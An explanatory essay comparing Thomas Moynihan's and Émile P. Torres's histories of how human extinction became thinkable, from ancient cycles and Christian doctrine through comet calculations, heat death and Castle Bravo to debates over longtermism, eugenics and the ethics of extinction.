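# How human extinction became thinkable, in the histories of Thomas Moynihan and Émile P. Torres

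## What are the two books, and why was extinction once unthinkable?

Researchers now study human extinction as a scientific and political problem, and some of them estimate the odds that nuclear war, engineered pandemics or advanced AI will cause it. Two books tell the history of the idea at length. Thomas Moynihan's *X-Risk: How Humanity Discovered Its Own Extinction* came out in 2020, and Émile P. Torres's *Human Extinction* followed in July 2023, with a copyright date of 2024. Both authors hold that for most of Western history almost nobody believed humanity could vanish for good, but they disagree about why.

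Both histories use two terms throughout. An existential risk is a threat of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential, so a collapse that left survivors but no hope of recovery would count. Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority, or in its strong form the most important one.

### The authors and their books

Moynihan came to the subject from English literature. As a student he met a style of criticism, descended from Jacques Derrida and Michel Foucault, whose practitioners distrust claims of intellectual progress. He wanted to answer them with a clear case of progress, he explains in Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*, and the discovery of human extinction looked like one. He could find hundreds of books on apocalypse and Judgement Day but none on the history of this idea, so he wrote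 his Oxford doctoral thesis on it, *The intellectual discovery of human extinction* (2019). He then worked with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre devoted to preventing extinction that the philosopher Nick Bostrom helped to found. Tyler Harper (2021), in *Elites Against Extinction*, a critical review of Moynihan's book *X-Risk*, calls him the institute's "informal in-house historian". Moynihan has said that history should change present priorities, and that he wrote the book partly to bring the ideas behind longtermism to a wider public.

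Moynihan arranges his book by field of inquiry. The chapter on astrobiology covers the old belief in a universe full of life and how people lost it. Under geoscience, he discusses fossils, which gave evidence that species die out. The chapter on forecasting covers population statistics and probability, which let people treat humanity as a single aggregate and quantify the dangers facing it. The chapter on omnicide, the killing of everyone by human action, discusses thinkers who doubted that extinction would be a loss. Under the last theme, vocation, he argues from Immanuel Kant that values are laws rational beings give themselves, and that rational beings must therefore look after their own survival.

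Torres grew up in a fundamentalist evangelical family in Maryland that often talked about the Rapture, when Christ is supposed to carry believers up to heaven. They trace their interest in the end of the world to that childhood, though they later became an atheist. For about the first ten years of their career, they belonged to the longtermist movement and also called themselves a transhumanist, someone who hopes to re-engineer the human species with technology. Singularity Weblog's *Émile Torres on Transhumanism, Longtermism and Existential Risks* lists some of their posts: writer for the Future of Life Institute, research assistant to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, and affiliate scholar at the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. They then turned against longtermism and became one of its fiercest critics. In 2020 they began a doctorate at Leibniz University Hannover, and their thesis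 has the same title as the book.

*Human Extinction* has two parts. Part 1, "Existential Moods", is the history. An existential mood is a period's shared assumptions about whether humanity could die out, how likely that is, how soon it could happen and by what means. Torres calls the means, such as a nuclear war or an asteroid, kill mechanisms. Part 2, "Existential Ethics", opens with the question of what human extinction is, and follows the arguments about whether it would be good or bad from early remarks to recent philosophy. Torres bases this part on a distinction between Going Extinct, the process of dying out, and Being Extinct, the state that follows. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) gives a compact version.

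Moynihan treats the history itself as an argument that people should care about extinction. Torres separates what people believed, in Part 1, from what they ought to conclude, in Part 2, so a reader can accept the first part and reject the second.

### Demographic, terminal and final extinction

Much of the history depends on what "extinction" means. Torres distinguishes at least six kinds of human extinction, three of which are needed here.

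Demographic extinction is the complete disappearance of the species, whether or not it later returns. If a flood drowned everyone, that would be demographic extinction even if a new human race appeared ages later. Terminal extinction is complete and permanent, like the dodo's. Final extinction is terminal extinction that also leaves no worthy successors, as when the last people die on a frozen planet and nothing takes their place.

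*AI and the threat of "human extinction"* (Torres, 2023) uses an example to distinguish terminal from final extinction. Suppose that genetic engineers create a new "posthuman" species over a generation or two, and the remaining members of *Homo sapiens* then die out. This would be terminal extinction, because our species would have disappeared for ever, but not final extinction, because it would have left successors. Whether it would be a disaster depends on what one wanted to preserve.

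Torres's labels have shifted a little. In that essay, from June 2023, any successor was enough to avert final extinction, and Torres used "normative extinction" for cases where the successors lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness. In *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral* (2026), they added "worthy", in brackets, to the definition of final extinction. In October 2023, writing for a general audience in Salon's *We're all gonna die!*, they used the terms "weak" and "strong" extinction. These correspond to demographic and terminal extinction, except that "weak" extinction is temporary, while demographic extinction may or may not be.

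Every terminal extinction is also a demographic one, but not every demographic extinction is terminal. Several ancient philosophers expected only the demographic kind. They thought every human being would die, but took it for granted that humans would exist again.

### Humans who always return

Xenophanes, a Greek philosopher born around 570 BC, inferred from fossils of sea creatures found on dry land, on islands such as Malta and Paros, that the Earth alternates between wet and dry phases. Life flourishes in the dry phase until the waters rise, cover the land and kill every human being. When the land dries out, humans appear again. According to Torres in Salon, Xenophanes thought this had happened infinitely often and would go on happening forever. Empedocles and the Stoics held similar theories. On such a view, humanity will certainly die out, but never permanently.

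Moynihan sees a more general belief in the ancient cycles. The principle of plenitude says that every genuine possibility is realised at some time or in some place. Humans exist, so they are possible. If a catastrophe killed all humans, they would still be possible, so on this principle they must sooner or later exist again, here or on another world. The same holds for whatever humans value. Wisdom and justice can vanish from one place, but the universe as a whole never loses them, and human carelessness cannot reduce the total.

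In *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction* (2020), a timeline adapted from his book, Moynihan gives the ancient examples. Plato wrote of cataclysms that had wiped out earlier humanities, but as part of an eternal cycle. The Roman poet Lucretius wrote of humankind perishing, but also believed that time makes up for every loss. Aristotle thought that each art and science had probably reached its height and perished again "infinitely often". Someone who believes everything has happened before has no reason to look for unprecedented dangers.

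When astronomers gave up the idea that the Earth was the centre of everything, people kept the idea of plenitude but applied it to space instead of time. By the 1600s educated Europeans accepted that suns and planets could perish, but they also supposed that the sky was full of other inhabited worlds, like those in Bernard de Fontenelle's *Conversations on the Plurality of Worlds* (1686). Kant wrote that he would bet everything he owned on at least one of the visible planets being inhabited. Edmond Halley allowed that there could be life inside the Earth. Moynihan calls the resulting attitude "cosmic nonchalance". If there are people everywhere, the death of one planet's people is a very small loss to the universe, and some philosophers said outright that threats to the Earth should therefore worry no one.

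Moynihan traces this to a failure to separate how the world is from how it ought to be. People felt that a lifeless region of space would be a waste, and that because waste is bad, no such region could exist. Life may yet turn out to exist elsewhere, but Moynihan objects that people were certain of it before they had any evidence, and that their certainty gave them an excuse not to care what happened on Earth.

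Plenitude is reassuring only to someone who thinks of humanity as a fixed form that nature can produce again and again. Plato and Aristotle thought of kinds in roughly that way. Today biologists define a species partly by descent, so humanlike creatures that arose independently on another planet would not belong to *Homo sapiens*, and their existence would not save our species from terminal extinction.

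### Humans whom God cannot do without

According to Torres, Christianity ruled out even the temporary extinction that Xenophanes had allowed. Torres dates the change to the fourth and fifth centuries, when the edicts of Milan (313) and Thessalonica (380) helped the religion spread through the Roman Empire. Two lines of Christian thought each implied that humanity could not go extinct.

For a believer, Torres writes, asking whether humanity could go extinct would have been like asking whether circles can have corners. One reason was the belief that every human being has an immortal soul. Since humanity is just the sum of all human beings, it had to be immortal too. The other reason was the belief that God's plan includes a last judgement, which requires people to judge. Believers thought this world rewards the wicked and punishes the good often enough that only such a judgement could put things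 right.

The argument from the soul is the weaker of the two, because if every human body died and every soul lived on in heaven, a biologist would still say that the species had gone extinct. The argument from God's plan does rule out extinction. In the version Torres describes, humanity survives the final catastrophe and lives with God in heaven on Earth for ever, so the Earth could never go for ages without people, even if they would later return.

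Moynihan stresses plenitude and Torres stresses Christianity, but their explanations overlap. Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, names two obstacles, the first of which is the Great Chain of Being. This was the belief that nature was a complete series of creatures because a perfect God had made it, so no link could ever go missing. It is closely related to plenitude and rules out the extinction of any species, including humans. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, add two more obstacles: a belief that humans stood apart from the rest of nature, so that people did not take the extinction of mammoths as evidence about their own future, and the lack of any kill mechanism that scientists agreed on. Moynihan also counts trust in God among the reasons people thought value indestructible.

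Moynihan and Torres disagree about how much the decline of religion mattered. Moynihan argues that the basic assumption was that value could not be destroyed, and that God was one of several things people took to guarantee it. Torres argues that belief in the Great Chain of Being collapsed first, but that human extinction became thinkable only once Christianity had declined among the educated. Moynihan therefore traces the turning point to astronomy, geology and the mathematics of chance, while Torres traces it to the decline of religion.

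Neither obstacle alone can explain the whole period. Christianity cannot have reassured Lucretius, who wrote before it existed. He denied that the gods run the world or that souls outlive bodies, yet he expected that whatever perished would eventually be replaced. Endless cycles fit badly with a religion in which history runs once, from creation to judgement, so the Greek form of plenitude is unlikely to have reassured a medieval monk.

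Moynihan's own timeline also includes a case that favours Torres's emphasis, at least for the Middle Ages. Around 1300, theologians such as William of Ockham carried out thought experiments about a possible world with no human minds in it. They could conceive of such a world, but because of their faith, they were sure God would never make one. So "unthinkable" can mean either having no concept of human extinction or having the concept but being sure that it describes nothing real.

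### Apocalypse and extinction as false friends

People have foretold the end of the world for as long as they have written stories down. Beard and Torres note that the Mesopotamian flood myth, in which all but two humans drown, may be the oldest written story. This seems to contradict the claim that extinction is a modern idea.

Moynihan answers that apocalypse and extinction are "false friends", the linguists' term for words that look alike in two languages but mean different things, as the German *Gift* means poison. "Apocalypse" comes from a word for unveiling, and an apocalypse reveals the moral point of history. The good are rewarded, the wicked are punished, and everything that happened turns out to have had a reason. Extinction reveals no such point. It removes the only beings known to ask for reasons, and the universe goes on without them. Moynihan's most repeated line is that apocalypse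 secures a sense of an ending, while extinction "anticipates the ending of sense". In FUTURES Podcast's *Humanity's Uncertain Future w/ Thomas Moynihan* he adds that nobody would be left to regret the mistakes that led to it.

The two ideas also call for different responses. God fixes the date of the apocalypse, and the believer's task is to be ready. Alexander Pope, in his *Essay on Man* (1733), compared humanity to a lamb that plays happily because it does not know the day of its slaughter, and described a God who watches a bubble burst and a world burst with the same calm. Extinction, by contrast, might be an accident, which people can foresee and prevent. Moynihan therefore also contrasts prophecy, which allows no error, with forecasting, which improves as people learn from their mistakes. Torres distinguishes the two ideas in much the same way, arguing that Christians expected the world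 to be transformed but never expected humanity to end.

This is a convincing account of what the two beliefs contain. But Moynihan goes further. When an interviewer asked how religious apocalypse relates to existential risk, he replied that it doesn't relate at all. That does not follow, because one idea can differ from another in content and still get its images, plots and dread from it. Torres's own path from the Rapture to the study of extinction suggests that the two are at least somewhat connected.

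Moynihan's contrast is clearest for Christianity, but he extends it to ancient mythologies in general. In his timeline, he writes that none of them includes a physical universe that continues after humans are annihilated, and that the end of the world always carries some moral lesson. Beard and Torres similarly claim that many cultures' stories always end with humanity surviving on Earth, in an afterlife or through cosmic rebirth. Both claims are sweeping, and both pass over the differences between traditions in a sentence or two. Traditions of rebirth also fit the "false friends" argument less well than Christianity does. Xenophanes' floods, for example, involve no judgment and complete no moral story, so they differ from modern extinction only in that humans return.

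Both books rest mainly on Western sources. Moynihan covers Europe widely, including Russian writers whom English-language histories often leave out, but he usually includes ideas from outside Christendom because European thinkers later used them. He mentions the Persian theologian al-Ghazali for treating possibility as a matter of logical coherence rather than past experience, and Indian mathematics for the numerals that made long timespans easy to calculate. He does not discuss what al-Ghazali's contemporaries believed about the end of humanity. Even for the West, the evidence that "virtually everyone" thought humanity indestructible comes largely from the writings of philosophers and theologians, since peasants left few records of their views.

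In *Four Key Concepts*, Torres claims only that almost no one in the West believed human extinction was possible before the nineteenth century. Good evidence that even one non-Western people expected humans to vanish for good, while the gods or the forests remained, would refute Moynihan's broader claim but not Torres's.

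## When and why did human extinction become thinkable?

Moynihan places the crucial steps in the second half of the eighteenth century, while Torres places them in the nineteenth, especially the 1850s. The dates differ in large part because Moynihan looks for the first people who had the idea, while Torres looks for the time when it became widely shared.

### Moynihan's four phases

Moynihan's timeline divides the history into four phases. "Indestructible value" lasts from prehistory to about 1600 and covers ancient beliefs in cycles and medieval Christianity. "Cosmic nonchalance" runs from 1600 to 1800, when people counted on other inhabited worlds to make up for any loss. "Cosmic loneliness", from 1800 to 1950, began as people came to suspect that most of the universe is empty and hostile to life. Many accepted that humans could die out for good but did not think it likely to happen soon.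 Since about 1950, in the phase of "astronomical value", nuclear weapons have made extinction a concern for governments, and some thinkers have argued that an enormous amount of future value depends on human survival.

The dates are round numbers, and individual thinkers often don't fit them. In the 1770s, during the age of nonchalance, the French philosopher Baron d'Holbach wrote that if the Earth perished, our species would disappear with it forever. As late as 1918, many people believed that humanlike creatures would inevitably evolve again.

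Moynihan (2020), in *Existential risk and human extinction*, credits three sciences with the change: geoscience, demography and probability theory.

Geologists and fossil hunters provided a precedent for human extinction by showing that other species had died out. In the 1680s Robert Hooke and Edmond Halley suggested that cataclysms had wiped out prehistoric species, but few naturalists agreed. From the 1740s, reports of gigantic bones from Siberia and America led some naturalists to wonder whether the animals had died out. The French zoologist Georges Cuvier showed that the bones belonged to mammoths and mastodons, and by 1800 he had identified 23 extinct species. In 1778 the French naturalist Georges Buffon had used experiments to calculate how long the Earth would stay habitable before becoming permanently uninhabitable.

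Demographers taught people to think of humanity as one worldwide population, which could in principle shrink to zero. In 1721 Montesquieu wrote of humanity dying out through infertility. In 1844 the Russian prince Vladimir Odoevsky, reacting to Thomas Malthus's theory of overpopulation, wrote a story in which humanity multiplies until it exhausts its resources, civilisation collapses, and people deliberately blow themselves up. Moynihan calls this the first speculation about omnicide.

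Probability theory gave people a way to reason about disasters that had never happened. In 1564 Gerolamo Cardano treated each throw of the dice as one outcome among all the possible ones. Thomas Bayes's work, published in 1763, gave rules for assigning a probability before any trial. Ten years later the astronomer Joseph Jérôme Lalande calculated the odds of a disastrous encounter with a comet.

None of this forced anyone to give up the principle of plenitude. A reader of Cuvier could accept that mammoths were extinct and still expect humans to reappear on another planet. Moynihan therefore also credits Kant, who in 1781 criticised the habit of confusing how the world is with how it ought to be.

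### The Victorian setback and Fermi's paradox

After 1830 the idea became less accepted. Geologists and astronomers came to explain the past through slow, steady processes, and they regarded talk of planet-wide catastrophes as disreputable. Moynihan thinks this hindered research on large disasters for over a century.

Many early readers of Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) took evolution to mean steady improvement, and reasoned that a species as adaptable as ours would not just die out but would give way to something better. In Torres's terms, that would be terminal extinction but not final extinction, and believers in progress considered it good news. Victorians worried more that humanity would degenerate. This fear helped to inspire the eugenics movement, and Harper complains that *X-Risk* never uses the word "eugenics", an omission he considers deliberate.

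Beard and Torres give Darwin almost the opposite role, because he undermined the belief that humans stand apart from nature. Darwin's book could well have had both effects. A Victorian could accept that humans were animals, and therefore could go extinct, while trusting that evolution was leading to something better.

According to Moynihan, the First World War made many intellectuals think about omnicide, and the atomic bomb shook their faith in inevitable progress. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi raised what became known as Fermi's paradox: if the universe is so large and old, why has nobody seen any sign of other civilisations? In the 1960s astronomers began listening for alien signals and heard nothing, while biologists started to insist that humanlike creatures would not necessarily evolve on other planets. In the age of nonchalance, people had assumed that intelligent life would continue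 on other worlds if humanity died out. If there are no other inhabited worlds, human extinction might leave no intelligent life anywhere. Fermi's paradox makes it hard to assume that the galaxy is full of civilisations, though it does not prove that there are no others, since they might be quiet or far away.

### Torres's five moods

Torres describes sudden shifts between existential moods rather than gradual phases. A shift happens when a worldview stops blocking the idea of extinction, or when scientists find a credible way for humanity to be killed off.

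In Salon, Torres explains why losing a religious worldview was not enough to make human extinction seem like a real danger. Someone could stop believing that God guarantees humanity's survival and still see nothing in the world that could end it. Similarly, no law of biology rules out unicorns, but nobody expects to find one, because evolution never produced them.

Torres counts four ruptures, which separate five moods. The first mood, the belief that humanity is indestructible, lasted from antiquity until the nineteenth century.

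#### The 1850s: secularisation and heat death

During the nineteenth century, Christianity lost its authority among many educated people. In the early 1850s, physicists discovered the second law of thermodynamics, which implies that the energy available to do work in a closed system decreases over time. They concluded that the sun would burn out, the Earth would freeze, and the whole universe would end in a uniform, lifeless state, later known as heat death. Extinction, once considered impossible, now seemed certain, though they thought it was tens of millions of years away. H. G. Wells popularized the idea in *The Time Machine* (1895), whose hero travels 30 million years ahead and finds the Earth cold, dark and nearly lifeless.

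Moynihan gives heat death a much smaller role. He dates it to 1865, when Rudolf Clausius named entropy, and says it seemed too far off to be pressing. The difference in dates hardly matters, since Clausius was naming a quantity that physicists already used. The disagreement about importance is harder to settle. Torres's evidence comes from scientists, philosophers and novelists, so it is better evidence of the mood among intellectuals than in society at large. It does show that the fear of degeneration had not simply replaced the fear of extinction. One scientist Torres quotes imagined the last people on a freezing Earth as "a few scattered families of degraded human beings" in snow huts near the equator.

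#### 1954: Castle Bravo

Torres (2023), in *A Fireball in the Marshall Islands*, argues that the fear of nuclear extinction began nine years after Hiroshima, later than many people assume. In August 1945 the philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote that humanity must acquire some common sense or "we shall all perish", but the worst case he described was a return to small farming communities, as in the Dark Ages. Most people at the time saw atomic bombs as much bigger versions of existing weapons. They thought the bombs could end a civilisation but would leave survivors.

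The United States tested the first hydrogen bomb in late 1952. On 1 March 1954 it exploded another, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Physicists had expected a yield of about six megatons, but it was about 15. Radioactive coral dust fell on roughly 7,000 square miles of the Pacific and sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, whose radio operator later died. Traces of the fallout reached Japan, India, Australia, the United States and Europe. If one bomb could do this, a war with many such bombs might poison every inhabited region. On 23 December, Bertrand Russell warned BBC listeners that such a war could bring "universal death". In 1959 the theatre critic Kenneth Tynan coined the word "omnicide".

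Russell is Torres's best evidence, because he described the worst case twice and changed his mind after the test. Torres also claims that references to human extinction were almost absent before 1954 and common immediately afterwards. That may be right, but the essay supports it with examples rather than a count, and there are earlier cases. Winston Churchill published an article called "Shall We All Commit Suicide?" in 1924, and *The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule* describes a major "extinction panic" in that decade. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller feared that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and in 1950 Leó Szilárd suggested that a "cobalt bomb" could kill all life on the planet.

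Torres could reply that nobody in the 1920s had a weapon that could kill everyone, and that Szilárd's bomb was only a proposal. But in that case, the fear already existed, and only the physical evidence was new in 1954.

A kill mechanism can also change the mood even if it could not actually cause extinction. Torres notes that, according to the most recent studies, even an all-out thermonuclear war would not cause human extinction. Russell and Einstein's fear of fallout was reasonable given the science of their day, but they seem to have overestimated the danger.

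#### 1980 to 1990: the asteroid and the crater

In Torres's account, people feared what humans might do during most of the Cold War but thought nature posed no threat to humanity, at least for the next few million years. In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez and their colleagues proposed that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs. They had found a thin layer of iridium, a metal that is rare in the Earth's crust, at sites around the world. Many palaeontologists rejected the idea, partly because nobody had identified a crater. In 1990 researchers identified one of the right age, 66 million years, at Chicxulub in Mexico, and most scientists soon accepted that global natural catastrophes happen.

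According to Beard and Torres, the Alvarez hypothesis also partly inspired research on nuclear winter. Under the hypothesis, the asteroid threw up dust that blocked out sunlight, as soot from burning cities would after a nuclear war.

#### The present: a more dangerous century

The latest rupture is the belief that this century will be even more dangerous than the twentieth. In 2003 the cosmologist Martin Rees put civilisation's chance of surviving the next hundred years at perhaps 50%, though Beard and Torres think the figure has little scientific value. In a survey cited by Salon, four in ten Americans thought there was a 50% chance that climate change would wipe out humanity. AI now adds to these fears.

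This rupture fits Torres's model less well than the others because no worldview collapsed and no single discovery set it off. Instead, people seem to be extrapolating. People have kept inventing new kill mechanisms, and scientists have kept noticing ones that had always been there, such as supervolcanoes, so it is natural to expect more.

### A test case: comets

Torres says in Salon that people had imagined many global disasters before the 1850s, including comet impacts, but that these ideas were "hardly more than hand-waving". Moynihan dates the first use of probability theory on a global catastrophe to Lalande's comet calculations of 1773. A Big Think article covers the story in detail.

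In 1705 Halley predicted that the comet he had seen in 1682 would return in 1758. It did, which showed that astronomers could forecast comets' returns. In 1770 another comet passed closer to the Earth than any other on record. Three years later Lalande asked what would happen if a comet's path crossed the Earth's orbit. He put the chance of a direct collision at 1 in 76,000. He worried more about a near miss, in which the comet's gravity would raise tidal waves thousands of metres high, and put the chance of this at 1 in 8,000. Since most comets do not cross our orbit, he estimated the overall chance of such a near miss at 1 in 64,000 a year. Parisians panicked at a rumour that he had predicted a collision within a fortnight, and he had to correct it in the newspapers.

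Lalande thought the risk too small to worry about. Whether he was right depends partly on how long one expects the world to last. If the chance is 1 in 64,000 each year, the chance of at least one such disaster in *N* years is 1 − (1 − 1/64,000)^*N*. This is about 9% over 6,000 years and nearly 100% over a million. Many people in Lalande's day still thought in thousands or tens of thousands of years, so this calculation became much more alarming once geologists had shown how old the Earth was. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote that the small probability of a collision could, "by accumulating during a long succession of ages, become very great".

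In 1810 the astronomer Wilhelm Olbers estimated that a comet hits the Earth once every 220 million years, which would mean about twenty collisions in the Earth's 4.5 billion years. But when scientists in the early twentieth century found that the Earth was billions of years old, many of them took life's long survival as evidence that large catastrophes did not happen. In 1940 the geologist Kirtley Mather dismissed fears of a collision as having no foundation in astronomy. The argument from survival is weak because only people on a planet where life survived can make it.

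Torres is too harsh on the early calculations, because Lalande and Olbers were leading astronomers who worked from the orbits of real comets. But Torres is right that few people took the threat seriously. After Olbers published his estimate, magazines joked that there was still time to prepare.

The comet calculations are also weaker evidence for Moynihan than they first appear. Laplace imagined a collision destroying civilisation, but he was confident that civilisation would re-emerge. He had combined a kill mechanism with a probability without reaching the idea of permanent extinction.

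D'Holbach is a better example, because his remark about the Earth's destruction clearly describes terminal extinction. Torres says in Salon that the permanent sense of extinction did not appear in Western thought until the nineteenth century, but that date is too late, since d'Holbach made his remark in the 1770s. He was a famous atheist, though, which fits Torres's view that people had to give up Christianity before they could have the idea.

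### Byron, Shelley and what "thinkable" means

Fiction also helps to date the idea. In 1815 the volcano Tambora erupted in Indonesia, and its dust spoiled the following summer in Europe. These events probably inspired Lord Byron's poem "Darkness" (1816), which describes a dead Earth with no people left on it. In Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826), a plague kills everyone but the narrator near the end of the twenty-first century. Moynihan calls it the first proper depiction of such a catastrophe in which the rest of nature carries on. Jean-Baptiste Cousin de Grainville had already published a novel with the same title in 1805, in which the human population dwindles through infertility.

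All three works appeared decades before the second law of thermodynamics, so writers could imagine extinction without a kill mechanism that scientists accepted. Torres does not deny this, and cites Byron and Shelley as signs that Christianity was already in retreat. But imagining extinction does not mean expecting it. Byron is said to have worried about comets too, and to have suggested that people might one day use steam power to hurl mountains at one. Yet in the conversation that Beard and Torres quote, he says the globe will be destroyed by a comet, "as it often has been and will be destroyed". This sounds more like the ancient cycles than permanent extinction.

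In 1897, more than forty years after the discovery of the second law of thermodynamics, Wells complained that every reviewer in London would tell any author who wrote a story about human extinction that the theme was "utterly impossible". If he was not exaggerating much, London's book reviewers had not yet picked up the mood of cosmic doom.

The two histories often describe the same threat at different stages:

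| Threat | Early statement | Wide acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| The Earth becomes uninhabitable | Buffon, 1778 | After the second law, 1850s |
| A comet or asteroid strikes | Lalande, 1773 | After the Chicxulub crater, 1990 |
| Humans kill everyone | Odoevsky, 1844 | After Castle Bravo, 1954 |

Moynihan's dates are mostly in the middle column and Torres's in the last. In the introduction to *X-Risk*, Moynihan compares the idea of extinction to general relativity, which pioneers had to discover. We date general relativity from its discovery rather than from when most people had heard of it, so by this standard the eighteenth century is a fair answer. Torres is writing about moods, which have to be shared, so the views of a few philosophers and astronomers are not enough to date one.

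Torres does not seem to regard Moynihan's history as a rival. Beard and Torres refer readers to Moynihan's 2020 paper for more on the obstacles to the idea and thank him for his comments on their chapter.

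## Does the history support longtermism?

Moynihan and Torres tell largely compatible histories but draw opposite lessons from them. Moynihan thinks anyone who understands how people discovered extinction will see why preventing it should come first. Torres agrees that humanity could die out and that a catastrophe on that scale would be horrific, but rejects longtermism.

### Moynihan's argument from reason

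Moynihan's argument has four steps.

1. If values are laws that rational beings give themselves, as Kant held, there would be no morality without such beings.
2. Rational beings can vanish for good, contrary to the principle of plenitude.
3. Every duty needs somebody to carry it out. Protecting the existence of moral beings therefore comes before every other duty. Moynihan calls this "the imperative behind all imperatives".
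4. People correct their moral mistakes over the generations and discover duties their ancestors never imagined. There are probably more to discover, and only survivors can discover them. Moynihan borrows Bostrom's term for this benefit, "option value".

Longtermists usually argue from the huge number of people who could live in the future, but Moynihan's first three steps would work just as well if that number were only a few thousand.

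The third step is the weakest. Nobody can keep a promise unless somebody has made one, but that does not mean people have a duty to make promises. Similarly, every duty might depend on moral beings even if nobody has a duty to keep such beings in existence. If nobody existed, no duty would go unfulfilled. Moynihan needs a further premise, that a world with moral beings is better than a world without them.

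The philosopher Hans Jonas held something like this. Torres explains that Jonas called humans "the foothold for a moral universe in the physical world" and thought losing them would be extremely bad. Moynihan also writes of protecting the foothold of ethics. Readers who already share this conviction will find the third step persuasive, but other readers cannot get the conviction from the history of science.

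The argument from option value is stronger because it depends only on uncertainty. If humanity survives and later concludes that it should not have, it can still stop having children, whereas extinction cannot be reversed. For anyone who thinks that most lives contain more suffering than happiness, though, waiting means more suffering. Option value also counts against other irreversible steps. Yet Harper quotes Moynihan near the end of *X-Risk* recommending "bioenhancement" and suggesting that humanity must leave behind both the Earth and its evolutionary past, changes that would be hard to undo.

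A reviewer of *X-Risk* raised two further questions about the Kantian argument. One is whether it covers people who may never exist, since Kant demands respect for the autonomy of actual persons. Moynihan seems to assume that it does, since he writes that giving up the fight to maximise value would be an immoral surrender to extinction.

The other question is what people may sacrifice to preserve reason. Suppose humanity could survive only by destroying all non-rational life on Earth. If only rational nature has unconditional value, this looks acceptable, though many people would find it abhorrent. Or suppose some rational beings had to give up their lives so that others could go on. The reviewer did not present these cases as refutations, but they show that if one duty comes before all the others, Moynihan still has to explain what limits it.

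### What an idea's ancestry can show

Moynihan also thinks the history supports his conclusion. He argues that concern about extinction is the result of centuries in which people gradually took responsibility for their own future, rather than a Silicon Valley fad.

That is a good answer to the charge of faddishness, but an idea's age alone proves little. By Moynihan's own account, people believed in plenitude for some two thousand years without good reason. How an idea won acceptance matters more. People gave up plenitude because fossils and the lack of any sign of alien life counted against it. This is good evidence that humanity can vanish, but we can't infer from it how much people should sacrifice to prevent that.

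Whether humanity could end is a separate question from whether it should. The nineteenth-century German pessimists Philipp Mainländer and Eduard von Hartmann agreed with the thinkers Moynihan admires that humanity could end, but unlike them concluded that it should. Mainländer recommended celibacy. Von Hartmann, as Torres recounts, wanted people to go on developing science and civilisation until they found a way to end all life in the universe.

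Eugenics is also part of the idea's ancestry, and is the subject of Harper's complaint about *X-Risk*. In *Daedalus* (1923) the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane imagined a future in which embryos grow outside the womb. Without this technique, he wrote, civilisation would have collapsed, because the "less desirable" members of the population had more children. Moynihan describes Haldane's programme as the "daring task of redirecting our own evolution" and compares his artificial wombs to the ideas of the radical feminist Shulamith Firestone. Olaf Stapledon, a novelist whom Moynihan admires, gave a national broadcast in 1931 on "The Remaking of Man" that combined hopes for eugenics with warnings of extinction. In 1936 the biologist Julian Huxley predicted that humanity would gradually destroy itself unless it adopted eugenics widely.

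Moynihan seems not to have published a reply. Harper cannot prove that Moynihan left the word out on purpose, but the complaint is fair criticism of a history book. Many of the people who worried most about the future of the species between the 1880s and the 1940s were eugenicists, and readers need to know that.

It is weaker as an objection to longtermism, because the character of an idea's early supporters doesn't show whether the idea is right. But Moynihan cannot count the Enlightenment in favour of his cause and ignore Haldane. Harper draws the modest lesson that good intentions did not protect Haldane, who opposed imperialism, or Huxley, who opposed the Nazi programme, from a dangerous idea. Harper denies that today's researchers are villains, and calls it "rather hyperbolic" of Torres to write that Bostrom's philosophy "contains all the ingredients necessary for a genocidal catastrophe".

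Some longtermists accept part of this. *Noticing the Skulls, Longtermism Edition*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, calls the link between preventing extinction and racist or eugenic precedents "indisputable", but calls the claim that transhumanism is the same as eugenics "farcical".

### Three views of extinction

Torres returns to the distinction between Going Extinct and Being Extinct to show why people who accept the same facts disagree. A single person can likewise fear dying without minding being dead. Nearly everyone agrees that human extinction would be bad, at least to the extent that it caused suffering or cut lives short. Torres calls this the consensus view and sorts philosophers by what they add to it.

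On an equivalence view, extinction is exactly as bad as the process of Going Extinct. So if everyone freely chose not to have children, and nobody suffered for it, the end of humanity would not be bad. The utilitarian Jan Narveson concluded that people have no duty to keep the species going. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reached a similar result from contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. She argued that if extinction did no involuntary harm to people now alive, nobody would have grounds to reject a principle that allowed it.

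On a further-loss view, Being Extinct is an additional bad. Philosophers disagree about what would be lost. Total utilitarians, who want the world to contain as much well-being as possible, point to all the happy lives that nobody would live. Others point to unfinished projects, such as a complete scientific theory of the universe. The German philosopher Günther Anders wrote that everyone who had ever lived would die a "second death", because nobody would remember them. Moynihan also holds a further-loss view, since he thinks morality itself would be lost. Henry Sidgwick saw nothing wrong with celibacy, but in 1874 he called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". This consequence of the view most clearly separates these thinkers from Narveson.

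Pro-extinctionists hold that Being Extinct would be better than continuing to exist, because life contains so much suffering or because humans do so much damage to other living things. Most of them oppose killing anyone. The philosopher David Benatar, for instance, accepts extinction only if it happens because people decide not to have children.

| View | A catastrophe kills everyone | Everyone freely stops having children |
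|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Very bad, because of the suffering and deaths | Not bad, if nobody suffers |
| Further-loss | Very bad, and worse still because of what is lost | Still very bad |
| Pro-extinctionism | A terrible process, followed by a better state | An improvement |

### Parfit's comparison and Sagan's numbers

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills 100%. With today's population of 8 billion, the first war would kill 7.92 billion people, and the second would kill another 80 million. If only deaths count, the step from peace to the first war is 99 times as bad as the step from the first war to the second. Parfit thought the second step was much worse, because it would also prevent everything later generations might have enjoyed and achieved.

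The astronomer Carl Sagan had estimated the number of people in those generations the year before. He assumed that humanity would survive for another 10 million years, with a steady population of about 5 billion and an average lifespan of 100 years. That gives 500 trillion future people, about 60,000 times the number alive today.

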